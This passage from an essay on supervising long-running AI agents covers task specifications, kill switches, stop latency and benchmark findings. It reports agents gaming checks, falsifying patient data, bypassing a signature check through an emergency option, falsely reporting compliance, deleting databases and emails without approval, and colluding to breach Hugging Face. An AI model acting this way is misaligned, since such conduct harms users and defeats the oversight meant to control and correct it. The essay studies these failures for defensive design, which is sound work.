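# How much safety task instructions and a kill switch give when AI agents work for hours or days

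## Handing over a long task and keeping the right to stop it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. A long-horizon agent pursues one task through many such actions, over minutes, hours or days, with little human input. Whoever hands over the task can usually control the agent in two ways. The first is the task specification, which is everything they tell the agent before it starts, including the goal, the limits, the permissions, the budget, and when to stop or ask. The second is the stop, which is any human interruption of the running agent, whether a pause, a change of course or a full halt.

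With task instructions and a kill switch in place, people can do something else while the agent works, so they may not be watching when it goes wrong.

### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. Ordinary software, called the agent program or harness, runs the model, carries out its requests and holds the passwords and access rights. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's request with standing instructions and sends the result to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is a single action on something outside the model, such as listing the files in a folder. The program carries out any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer,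 and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before then.

The loop doesn't require a person. According to the developer documentation of the AI company Anthropic, it doesn't return control to the software that started it until the tool calls end. It pauses for human approval only if someone has built in that step.

This division of labour also allows a stop to work when the model ignores it. The model reaches the outside world only through the agent program, so the program can halt the agent by refusing to run the next tool call, whatever text the model produces, unless an earlier call started something that runs by itself. A kill switch, in this sense, is a stop that works from outside the model and does not depend on the model obeying. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers both this kind of stop and one that works only if the model follows it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude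 Code works*, pressing Escape makes the program cancel the running tool call and wait. If the user types a correction instead, the message waits until the current calls finish, and then the model reads it and adjusts.

### Approval, automatic checks and a stop in reserve

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants a signature for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log, but their only control is an emergency switch that shuts off all activity. A user who sets the objectives in advance and keeps the right to stop the agent is closest to an observer, though many products also let the user redirect the agent while it works. Feng and colleagues think the risks of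 observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound over many steps. They make exceptions mainly for closed test environments and for work so complex that human intervention would make it worse.

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as it stood at the end of 2025. They found that business agents, once deployed, often start when an email arrives or a database changes, and finish without human involvement. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The researchers did not test the products, so some agents may have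 stop controls that aren't documented, and some documented controls may work badly.

The obvious alternative is to approve every action, but this is less safe than it seems because people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. The company also hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

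A third option is to have software do the checking. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. The testers caught six of the 116 it let through, so a tired human approver reviewing those commands would have added very little.

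Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a new default setting. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and people guarding their own data might read more carefully. Still, the fall in refusals as sessions went on looks like habit, which would affect real users too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they do pay attention to large, infrequent questions.

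Users can combine automatic checks with the right to stop the agent, and probably should. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Users can still stop the agent if it does something that the specification failed to exclude and the check failed to catch.

### An overnight job on a customer database

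Suppose a company tells an agent one evening to merge duplicate records in its customer database, correct addresses, and email every customer whose record has changed. The agent can write to the database and send mail from the company's account. The company made a backup at six o'clock. The employee who wrote the task has a stop command on her phone. She starts the job at ten and goes to bed.

At one in the morning the agent starts merging the records of different people who share a name and street address, such as a father and son, and emailing the merged details to both. The task specification was to merge duplicates, with no warning that relatives can look like duplicates, because nobody had thought of it. Each tool call on its own looks like the job the company asked for, and an automatic check could easily pass it.

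The company can restore the edited records from the backup but cannot recall the emails, and by breakfast the father may have read what his son has been buying. Sending them was an irreversible action, meaning one whose effects nobody can reasonably undo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists sending email, deleting files and making purchases as actions that always warrant approval. A company that lets the agent send email without approval is relying on its ability to stop the agent, which is poor protection against irreversible actions. Restoring the records also depends on the company's own preparation. Claude Code, for example, saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that it cannot do the same for actions on remote databases.

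HubSpot Breeze is one product close to this example. It lets businesses build agents that work on internal databases and company tools. It requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues regard the focus on internal systems as a natural sandbox that limits effects on the outside world, but an agent that also writes to customers is no longer limited in this way.

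### What a stop needs in order to prevent harm

For the employee's stop to prevent a harm that her instructions failed to exclude, several things have to go right:

1. Someone notices. A person or an alarm has to pick out the wrong merges from thousands of correct ones, at night.
2. Someone decides. Whoever notices needs the authority to halt the job and has to be willing to use it on incomplete evidence.
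3. The stop arrives in time. Each email that leaves between the first wrong merge and the halt is harm that the stop did not prevent.
4. The stop reaches everything that is running. Messages already waiting on the mail server will go out even if the model never produces another word.
5. People can repair what the agent has already done.
6. The agent has not worked against the stop, for example by disabling the command or moving its work elsewhere.

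A failure at any one of these points can prevent the stop from working. The probability that all six conditions hold is p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆, where p₁ is the probability that the first holds, p₂ is the probability that the second holds given the first, and so on. If every factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.53. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so a company that would notice the fault on one night in five has at most a 20% chance of meeting all six conditions, even with a faster switch.

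The product is slightly too pessimistic, because timing and repair can compensate for each other. If the agent only edited records, the company could stop it at seven in the morning and still restore everything from the backup. If the stop came before the first wrong merge took effect, there would be nothing to repair. But a backup can't undo the emails, so a stop after they are sent comes too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about approval, calling it "notification rather than control" when an agent consults a person after an irreversible action.

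Public discussion tends to focus on the switch itself, which may be the easiest part. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who considers a local cutoff "probably technically trivial". Vermeer thinks the difficulty is the incentives, because shutting a system down disrupts operations and puts its operator at a competitive disadvantage. The employee has a similar but smaller disincentive, because if she halts the job and nothing was wrong, she has to explain a half-cleaned database in the morning.

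A working stop button doesn't help if nobody presses it, as an accident with a much simpler machine shows. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. There was a marked stop button beside them that they needed no permission to press, but nobody did before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. An agent's error, such as a wrong merge in a database, would not be in plain view as this hazard was.

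Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, using two language models to code the cases, and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. This does not measure how often stops succeed, because an incident halted early may never be recorded. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing part was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Users therefore cannot assume that an agent has a working kill switch. Halting an activity at one point may also leave it running at another. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that anyone ordering a shutdown establish where the incident originates, which mechanism will halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism, and how to verify that it worked. Possible mechanisms range from blocking a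 single network address to disconnecting a data centre.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that kill switches and rollbacks might not work for agents at all because of their speed, scale and irreversible actions. This is right about the emails but too broad as a general claim, since stopping the agent and restoring a backup would do most of what the company needs for the database edits.

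The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets a demanding standard for interrupting agents. Its companion report on agents lists interruptibility among ten principles and defines it as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. The report recommends that developers build those mechanisms outside the model's reasoning loop. It also makes whoever controls the environment the agent runs in responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects.

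Most stops in use fall well short of this. Pressing Escape in Claude Code pauses the agent and lets the user redirect it, but doesn't undo anything the agent has done on a remote system. The overnight job fails the test as soon as it sends the first email, because no operator can reverse that. The word "safely" also means that the halt should end in a safe state, in which the system does no further harm and people can inspect or restart it. A database left halfway through a merge may not be in such a state.

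The definition is strict, but it covers only what operators are able to do. The companion report deals with monitoring and human judgement under separate principles. An agent that only edited the database could therefore fully meet the interruptibility standard and still merge the wrong customers' records until morning, because nobody was awake to interrupt it.

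## Writing the task, and what instructions cannot rule out

If nobody will be awake to interrupt an agent, the task specification has to rule out as much harm as it can before the job starts. A full specification has seven parts: the goal, a test of success, forbidden actions, permissions, limits on time and money, conditions for asking a person, and an accepted way to report failure. The employee in the database example wrote the goal and left most of the rest to the agent. The table compares her version with one she could have written in another twenty minutes.

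| Part | Weak version | Better version | Harm the better version prevents or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Merge duplicates, correct addresses, email everyone whose record has changed | Merge records that belong to the same person, correct addresses, draft an email to everyone whose record has changed | Merging two people who merely look alike on paper |
| Success test | No duplicates left | Every merged pair shares a name, date of birth and phone number; the number of merges doesn't count | Merging a father and son who share a name and address |
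| Forbidden actions | None | Never delete an original record or change payment details | Losses that are hard to trace later |
| Permissions | The live database and the company's mail account | A copy of the customer table, and a folder for drafts | Emails that nobody can recall |
| Budget | None | 300 merges, four hours and $50, then stop | One mistake repeated thousands of times by morning |
| When to ask | Not mentioned | List any pair that matches only on name and address, and leave it alone | Guesses in doubtful cases |
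| Reporting failure | "Finish by morning" | An unfinished job with a list of open cases is a good result | Forced matches and invented data |

Under the weak version, merging the father's record with the son's breaks no instruction. The better version forbids that merge even if its author never thought of relatives, because it requires the agent to have evidence that two records belong to one person before combining them. A requirement like this covers more unexpected cases than a list of prohibitions, which can include only mistakes that somebody has already imagined.

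There is evidence that the last row, permission to give up, changes what agents do. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave agents a batch of small data-entry tasks and told them that a script would check for an answer to each one. One of the task files was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script, saw that it tested only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. When the researchers told agents to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of made-up answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, where it fell to 7%. Permission to give up worked less well in programming tasks that contained a faulty test.

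### Why no specification is complete

The better version still has gaps. Suppose the database stores an unknown date of birth as 1 January 1900. If a father and son share a landline and both their dates are missing, their records pass the success test and the agent merges them. The employee could add a line about missing dates, but there will be another case she has not thought of.

Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts between people. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which would fix the reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, and thinking through and drafting the ones they can foresee takes time. Some conditions are impossible to describe unambiguously or to verify afterwards.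 Sometimes the parties leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what both sides would want if a hurricane destroyed the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions, the scoring rules developers use to train AI systems, are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that errors in them are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to value in advance.

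Contracts between people work even though they leave things out, because law and custom supply implied terms. Someone paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot whose reward depends only on boxes will knock it over. A language model can often supply the missing term because it has learned from text written by people who follow such customs, but it has no such source for the customs of a particular company.

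A measurable target makes the gaps more dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that rewarding the measurable part of a job can pull effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may teach to the test. In the database job, counting the duplicates removed is easy, but checking whether each merge joined records of the same person takes work, so the better version gives no credit for the number of merges.

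In specification gaming, an AI system meets the letter of its target in a way its user did not intend. In an early case, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle around hitting objects that scored points without finishing the race. Language models do similar things in office work. In one of the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a sales agent was short of its quarterly quota, and some models reached it by logging invalid sales. All the leading models they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards successful results, and found that this training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

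Later models still have this problem. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) in effect tested whether agents respect implied terms. It gave agents hard assignments where the context made clear that the work should be honest, and planted an opportunity to cheat, such as a colleague's finished answers. Averaged over ten kinds of work, the cheating rate was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 47% for GPT-6 Astra and 78% for Grok 4.7. In one protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next command. The assignments were designed to tempt agents, so ordinary tasks should produce less cheating. A low score doesn't prove that an agent is honest, only that it passed up the opportunities the researchers had planned.

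### Limits in words and limits in access rights

The employee can keep the agent from emailing customers in two ways. She can write "do not send email", which the model weighs against the rest of the prompt, including the instruction to finish the job. Or she can withhold access to the mail account, so that the mail server rejects any attempt to send, whatever the agent chooses.

A hospital scenario in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between forbidding an action and making it impossible. An agent was told to invite at least 50 patients a day to a clinical trial, and only those who met the medical criteria. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database were eligible. MiniMax M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as possible data-entry errors and overwrote them with values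 that passed the screening. Its instructions prohibited this, but it had write access to files it only needed to read. Read-only access would have prevented the falsification, but the agent could still have invited ineligible patients directly. Preventing that would have required a separate check in the invitation program.

Enforced limits also fail if the agent can use an exception to them. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to approve a batch of orders under the name of an authorised signer. The software rejected the signature, but the agent then released all 14 orders through an emergency option, which the same software let anyone use if they gave a reason. Only instructions can limit how an agent uses an option like this, even if software enforces the other limits.

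Tightening the environment helps a great deal. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a test of 13 models, the Reward Hacking Benchmark, in which such changes cut the rate of exploits by 87.7%. But access rights can only allow or block kinds of action. The agent needs permission to merge records to do its job, and no permission setting distinguishes a correct merge from a wrong one. The success test has to do that, and it is only a written instruction unless someone turns it into a program that checks each merge before the database accepts it.

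### What a longer task adds

A longer task takes the agent through more situations that whoever wrote the instructions did not foresee, and a limit that holds almost every time can still fail at some point. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a limit at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance that it breaks the limit at least once in *n* steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% over 100 steps and about 63% over 1,000. To bring the chance over 1,000 steps down to 1%, the chance per step would have to be about 0.001%, a hundred times smaller.

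Real steps are rarely independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can overstate or understate the risk. Often the risk depends on the job. Suppose nine in ten 1,000-step jobs contain no trap, and in the tenth the agent has a 1% chance of breaking the limit at every step. The average is still 0.1% per step, but only about 10% of jobs go wrong, each with about ten violations. The database job is probably like this, because an agent that wrongly merges one father and son will do the same with the next pair. A budget of 300 merges is most useful against this kind of repeated mistake. In other jobs the risk grows as the work goes on. If the chance per step rises from 0.1% to 0.5% halfway through, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 95%.

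The way agents manage memory can raise the risk. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long job approaches that limit, most agent programs have a model summarise the work so far, then discard the original text and continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The text it replaces includes the user's instructions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether an agent still follows an instruction after its context is summarised, following a case in which a real agent deleted a user's emails without approval. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to take no action until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the summary. After the summary, when a message asked it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. Repeating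 the instruction in that message reduced the number only to 13.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven models from different developers. None of them broke the rule while it was in view, but after one deliberately short summary they broke it in 30% of cases. The rules most at risk were company-specific ones, which only the employer can supply. Violations of these rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by 6 points, because models often follow those norms without an instruction.

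Longer jobs bring more summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents on programming tasks that lasted up to six hours and came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary had lost about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, although the summarising prompt asked for constraints to be kept. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule does not come back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. In these runs, however, cheating began before the first summary, so lost rules cannot explain why it started.

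Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover the first kind by rereading its own files, but an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents working from a summary were also more likely to carry on when they should have ended the task.

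This problem is fairly easy to remedy by keeping the limits outside the text that gets summarised. Wang and colleagues had a separate program collect the user's constraints and attach them to each summary, and more than 90% survived, compared with 17% on average under ordinary summarising. In Chen's tests, rules lost none of their effect when they were in the system message, which contains standing instructions that many agent programs resend unchanged. An employee gets more protection by putting her limits in the system message than by typing them into the chat.

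Gradual drift is harder to prevent, because each step looks reasonable given the one before. In the database job, the agent might begin by requiring identical phone numbers, then ignore differences in formatting, then accept a matching address where a number is missing, and by three in the morning be merging records on name and street alone. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a simulated building-permit office. The agent looked up the source records, which showed that a fire-safety inspection was still pending. It then wrote a summary reporting no obstacle and moved the permit to closure based on that summary.

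In tests of 12 models, a judge model rated as unsafe 68% of the runs on drifting objectives and 72% of the runs on instability over many steps. These rates are probably too high for an agent working alone, because a simulated user kept pushing for the unsafe action. They also come from conversations of at most four turns, so they are weak evidence of how drift develops overnight. Jia and colleagues conclude that permission controls are better suited to risks with clear boundaries than to drift.

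### How often agents break stated limits

Several benchmarks now measure what agents do when a constraint makes their target harder to reach. The one that produced the clinical-trial case has 40 scenarios, each with a role, explicit ethical or legal constraints, and a numerical target that the agent cannot reach honestly or can reach more easily by cheating. Li and colleagues ran each scenario in two versions, one that demanded the result ("we must ensure") and one that only mentioned that success depended on it. A panel of four models judged whether the agent had intentionally broken a constraint. The table gives the share of runs in which the panel found a violation, for six of the 12 models tested.

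| Model | Target mentioned | Target demanded | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

Nine of the 12 models broke constraints in at least a quarter of their runs. Softer wording helped less than one might hope, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini broke constraints slightly more often without the demand. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own violations, seven of the 11 that had committed any recognised at least 82% of them as unethical, so ignorance of the rules is not a good explanation. Newer models were not reliably better, since OpenAI's rate rose from 6% for GPT-5.1 to 21% for GPT-5.5.

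Agents preparing a journal submission manipulated the data in 67% of runs, while agents doing almost the same analysis for a grant renewal did so in under 5%. A company therefore cannot assume that an agent that behaves well in one job will behave well in another. The scenarios are synthetic stress tests, so the percentages are useful for comparing models but do not measure failure rates in ordinary work. Even Claude Opus 4.7, which had no failures, could have a true failure rate of up to about 9% in such scenarios.

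Lee and colleagues come closer to the overnight job, because in their tests the user hands over the task and leaves. They built 97 scenarios in seven simulated organisations and placed the same rule either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the agent would consult. In half of these runs they also made the agent persistent. They told it to see the task through, and whenever it stopped early, the agent program sent it back to work, up to six times. Averaged over 12 open models, the violation rates were:

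| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had rarely overlooked the document. In the runs with persistence, 98% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, and in most of the runs that a judge model examined, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Half of the violations that persistence added came before the agent received any message sending it back to work, so the opening instruction was enough to cause them. Telling an agent to "finish by morning" is therefore riskier than it looks. OpenAI's agents showed a similar tendency in a 2026 incident involving the company Hugging Face, when they persisted with tasks they could not solve.

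Individual models varied widely around these averages, from 1% for GLM 5.3 to 90% for gpt-oss-120b on document rules with persistence. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and they designed every scenario so that the agent could comply only by leaving the task unfinished. They also found that an agent's own account of its work is a poor safeguard. In 24 of the 39 violations that the judge examined, two of the models, Gemma 4 26B and Muse Glimmer 30B, falsely reported that they had complied.

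### How much clearer instructions help

The same experiment is also good evidence for writing the task carefully. Moving a rule from a document into the user's instructions cut violations by persistent agents from 43.6% to 8.5%, with nothing else changed. An employee who knows that the company's data policy forbids something should say so in the task, even if the agent can read the policy.

Explicit warnings help too, though less evenly. Jia and colleagues found that telling agents to mind their permissions and the risks of their actions reduced unsafe behaviour in most models, but helped less when the danger came from misleading information or long sequences of steps. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' sales setting, a specific prohibition brought gaming close to zero, but the researchers knew exactly which trick to forbid, which someone writing a real task usually doesn't. General appeals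 are less dependable. Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work to their prompts often reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

An agent can also ask about what the instructions leave out. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates what agents would gain if they received the information they request. When the background to the task was unclear, the completion rate would rise by 8 percentage points. When the limits were unclear, completion would hardly change and compliance would rise by 4.5 points, so asking questions seems to help agents complete tasks more than it helps them stay within limits.

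*Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask software users only relevant questions that they can answer. The model matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, and performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. The simulated users in that study answered before the work began, which would suit the overnight job. At ten in the evening the agent could ask whether two customers might share a name and address, and the employee would probably think of fathers and sons. She would be less likely to think of the missing birth dates. The agent might not come across those until one in the morning, when it could only add the pair to her list.

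## How much an agent does before a stop takes effect

Once the agent starts merging fathers with sons at one in the morning, it goes on merging records and sending emails until a stop takes effect. Abort latency is the time from the start of harmful behaviour until the last harmful action has ceased, and it has five parts. Suppose the company has an alarm that texts the employee when many of the merged pairs have different phone numbers. The night might then go as follows (the times are only illustrative):

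| Part of the latency | In the database job | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The alarm goes off and wakes the employee | 4 min |
| Deciding | She reads the log and concludes that the merges are wrong | 5 min |
| Sending the command | She opens the app and presses stop | 30 s |
| Halting | The agent program cancels the running tool call and starts no more | 5 s |
| Finishing queued actions | The mail server sends the messages it already holds | 25 s |

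The total is ten minutes. The number of actions before the halt is roughly:

actions = action rate × abort latency × number of agents

An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds makes 120 calls in ten minutes, and 20 such agents in parallel make 2,400. Without the alarm, the employee would find the problem at seven, six hours after the first wrong merge, and a single agent would have made 4,320 calls. An instant kill switch would shorten the ten minutes by five seconds, or one call per agent. The company would gain far more by shortening the nine minutes it takes to notice the problem and decide to stop the agents.

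The formula assumes that the agents work at a steady pace and all go wrong together. If only one of the 20 went wrong, it would make at most 120 harmful calls. But agents with the same task specification may well make the same mistake at about the same time, because any gap in the specification affects all of them.

A count of tool calls can also badly understate the harm, because one call can run a command that does thousands of things. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* (2026) reports a developer's claim, in a now-deleted Reddit post, that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. The claim may not be accurate, but an ordinary delete command can work that fast. Using the number of files deleted or emails sent in the formula, instead of the number of tool calls, gives a better estimate of harm.

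### How fast agents work

One call every five seconds is a realistic pace. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers' use of Claude Code and Codex. In the median step, the model took 4.9 seconds to generate its output and the tools took 0.1 seconds to run. The average pace was slower, about one call every 23 seconds, because the 4% of calls that ran for more than a minute took up 85% of the time spent on tools. At that pace, an agent makes about 26 calls in ten minutes instead of 120. The five-second pace suits the database job better, since editing a record or sending an email is quick.

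Claude Code holds a typed correction until the current tool calls finish, so long calls delay it. Tools took up about 60% of the agents' working time in Zhu and colleagues' data, so a correction typed at a random moment has roughly an even chance of arriving during a tool call that lasts more than a minute.

Agents are likely to get faster. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a fast mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If all of the generation time fell in proportion, a five-second step would take about two seconds, and an agent could make around 290 calls in ten minutes.

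How long agents run before handing control back also matters, because a stop is no use once the agent has finished. Anthropic measured this across Claude Code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured it for open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) measured whole sessions in one research lab, including the time the agent spent waiting for its user.

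| Source | What it timed | Median | Longest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | One turn of Claude Code | About 20 s | 55 min (99.9th percentile) |
| Zhu and colleagues | One user request | 38 s | 44 min (99th percentile) |
| Anthropic | One turn of Claude Code | About 45 s | Over 45 min (99.9th percentile) |
| Tiwari and colleagues | A whole session | 36 min | Over 2.6 hours |

Most runs are therefore over before a stop with a ten-minute latency could arrive. People are often slow to respond even when they are using the agent interactively. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median wait for a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes. An agent making a call every five seconds would make 17 calls in 1.4 minutes and 247 in 20.6 minutes. These users would presumably have reacted faster in an emergency, but only if they were looking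 at the screen.

All these figures come from programming, mostly with a person nearby, so they probably understate how long unattended agents run. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt in Claude Code led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. It excluded non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. Anthropic also notes that some multi-agent systems now run on their own for hours.

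Agents already commonly work in parallel. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, which is another agent that it starts. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, according to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face's systems. If each of the 700 had acted every five seconds, they would have taken 84,000 actions in ten minutes.

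### The chance of stopping in time

When an agent is sending unwanted emails one after another, even a late stop prevents the ones it hasn't sent yet. Other harms happen all at once, such as publishing a list of customers, and a stop prevents these only if it takes effect first.

A simple model gives the odds. Suppose the harm is complete after a random time that follows an exponential distribution with mean *T*. This means that the chance of completion in the next minute is always the same, however long the agent has already been misbehaving. The probability that the harm is still incomplete after a time *t* is exp(−*t*/*T*), so a stop with latency *L* arrives first with probability

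P(in time) = exp(−*L*/*T*)

With a latency of ten minutes and a mean of 30 minutes, the probability is exp(−1/3), or about 72%. If the mean is one minute, the probability is exp(−10), or about one in 22,000. The table gives the probability for other cases, and the last row is for the employee who sleeps until seven.

| Latency | Harm takes 1 minute on average | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
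| 10 seconds | 85% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 minute | 37% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 minutes | Below 0.01% | 72% | 97% |
| 6 hours | Practically zero | Below 0.01% | 30% |

For a 90% chance of stopping the agent before it does harm, the latency can be at most about a tenth of *T*, the average time the harm takes. If that average is half an hour, the limit is three minutes, which a person on duty could meet, but if it is a minute, the limit is six seconds, which hardly anyone could meet.

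These numbers assume a constant chance of completion, which is too pessimistic for harms that need several steps. If an agent has to find a password, then copy some data, then publish it, and each stage takes a random time averaging ten minutes, the mean time to finish is still 30 minutes. But a stop that takes effect after ten minutes is in time in 92% of cases, because the agent is unlikely to get through all three stages early.

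The model also treats the latency as fixed. If it varies around the same average, the odds of stopping the agent in time improve, because the employee is sometimes awake and looking at her phone. For an exponentially distributed latency with mean *L*, the probability becomes *T*/(*T* + *L*). That is 75% for the half-hour harm and 9% for the one-minute harm. The 9% is far better than one in 22,000 but still poor protection.

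Finally, the model assumes that latency doesn't depend on how fast the harm unfolds. Fast damage may be easier to spot, but it can also overload monitoring tools.

Running agents in parallel increases the number of actions taken before a stop takes effect and lowers the chance of stopping a harm in time. If any one of *n* agents can complete the harm independently, the first completion comes *n* times sooner on average, and the probability of stopping it falls to exp(−*nL*/*T*), where *L* is the stop latency and *T* is the mean time one agent takes to complete the harm. For 20 agents, a ten-minute latency and a 30-minute mean, that probability is about 0.1%.

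### When a single command does the damage

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that, according to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent deleted the database and its backups with one request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours. In a post quoted by PC Gamer, Crane said the agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials.

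Realistically, nobody could have prevented this by stopping the agent. Until the agent issued the command, it had done nothing harmful for anyone to notice. Someone watching the screen would then have had nine seconds to read the request, understand that it referred to the real database, and press a key. Even pressing the key within that time might not have helped, because cancelling the agent's tool call doesn't necessarily cancel a request that the provider has already accepted.

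A single destructive command does all its harm almost at once, so even a very fast stop comes too late. Protection has to be in place before the command runs. The company can withhold the access rights, have software check the command, or impose a hold period, a deliberate delay during which someone can cancel the action.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of automation acting faster than the people in charge could respond comes from Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, and did not involve AI. Knight's trading made up about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US market regulator.

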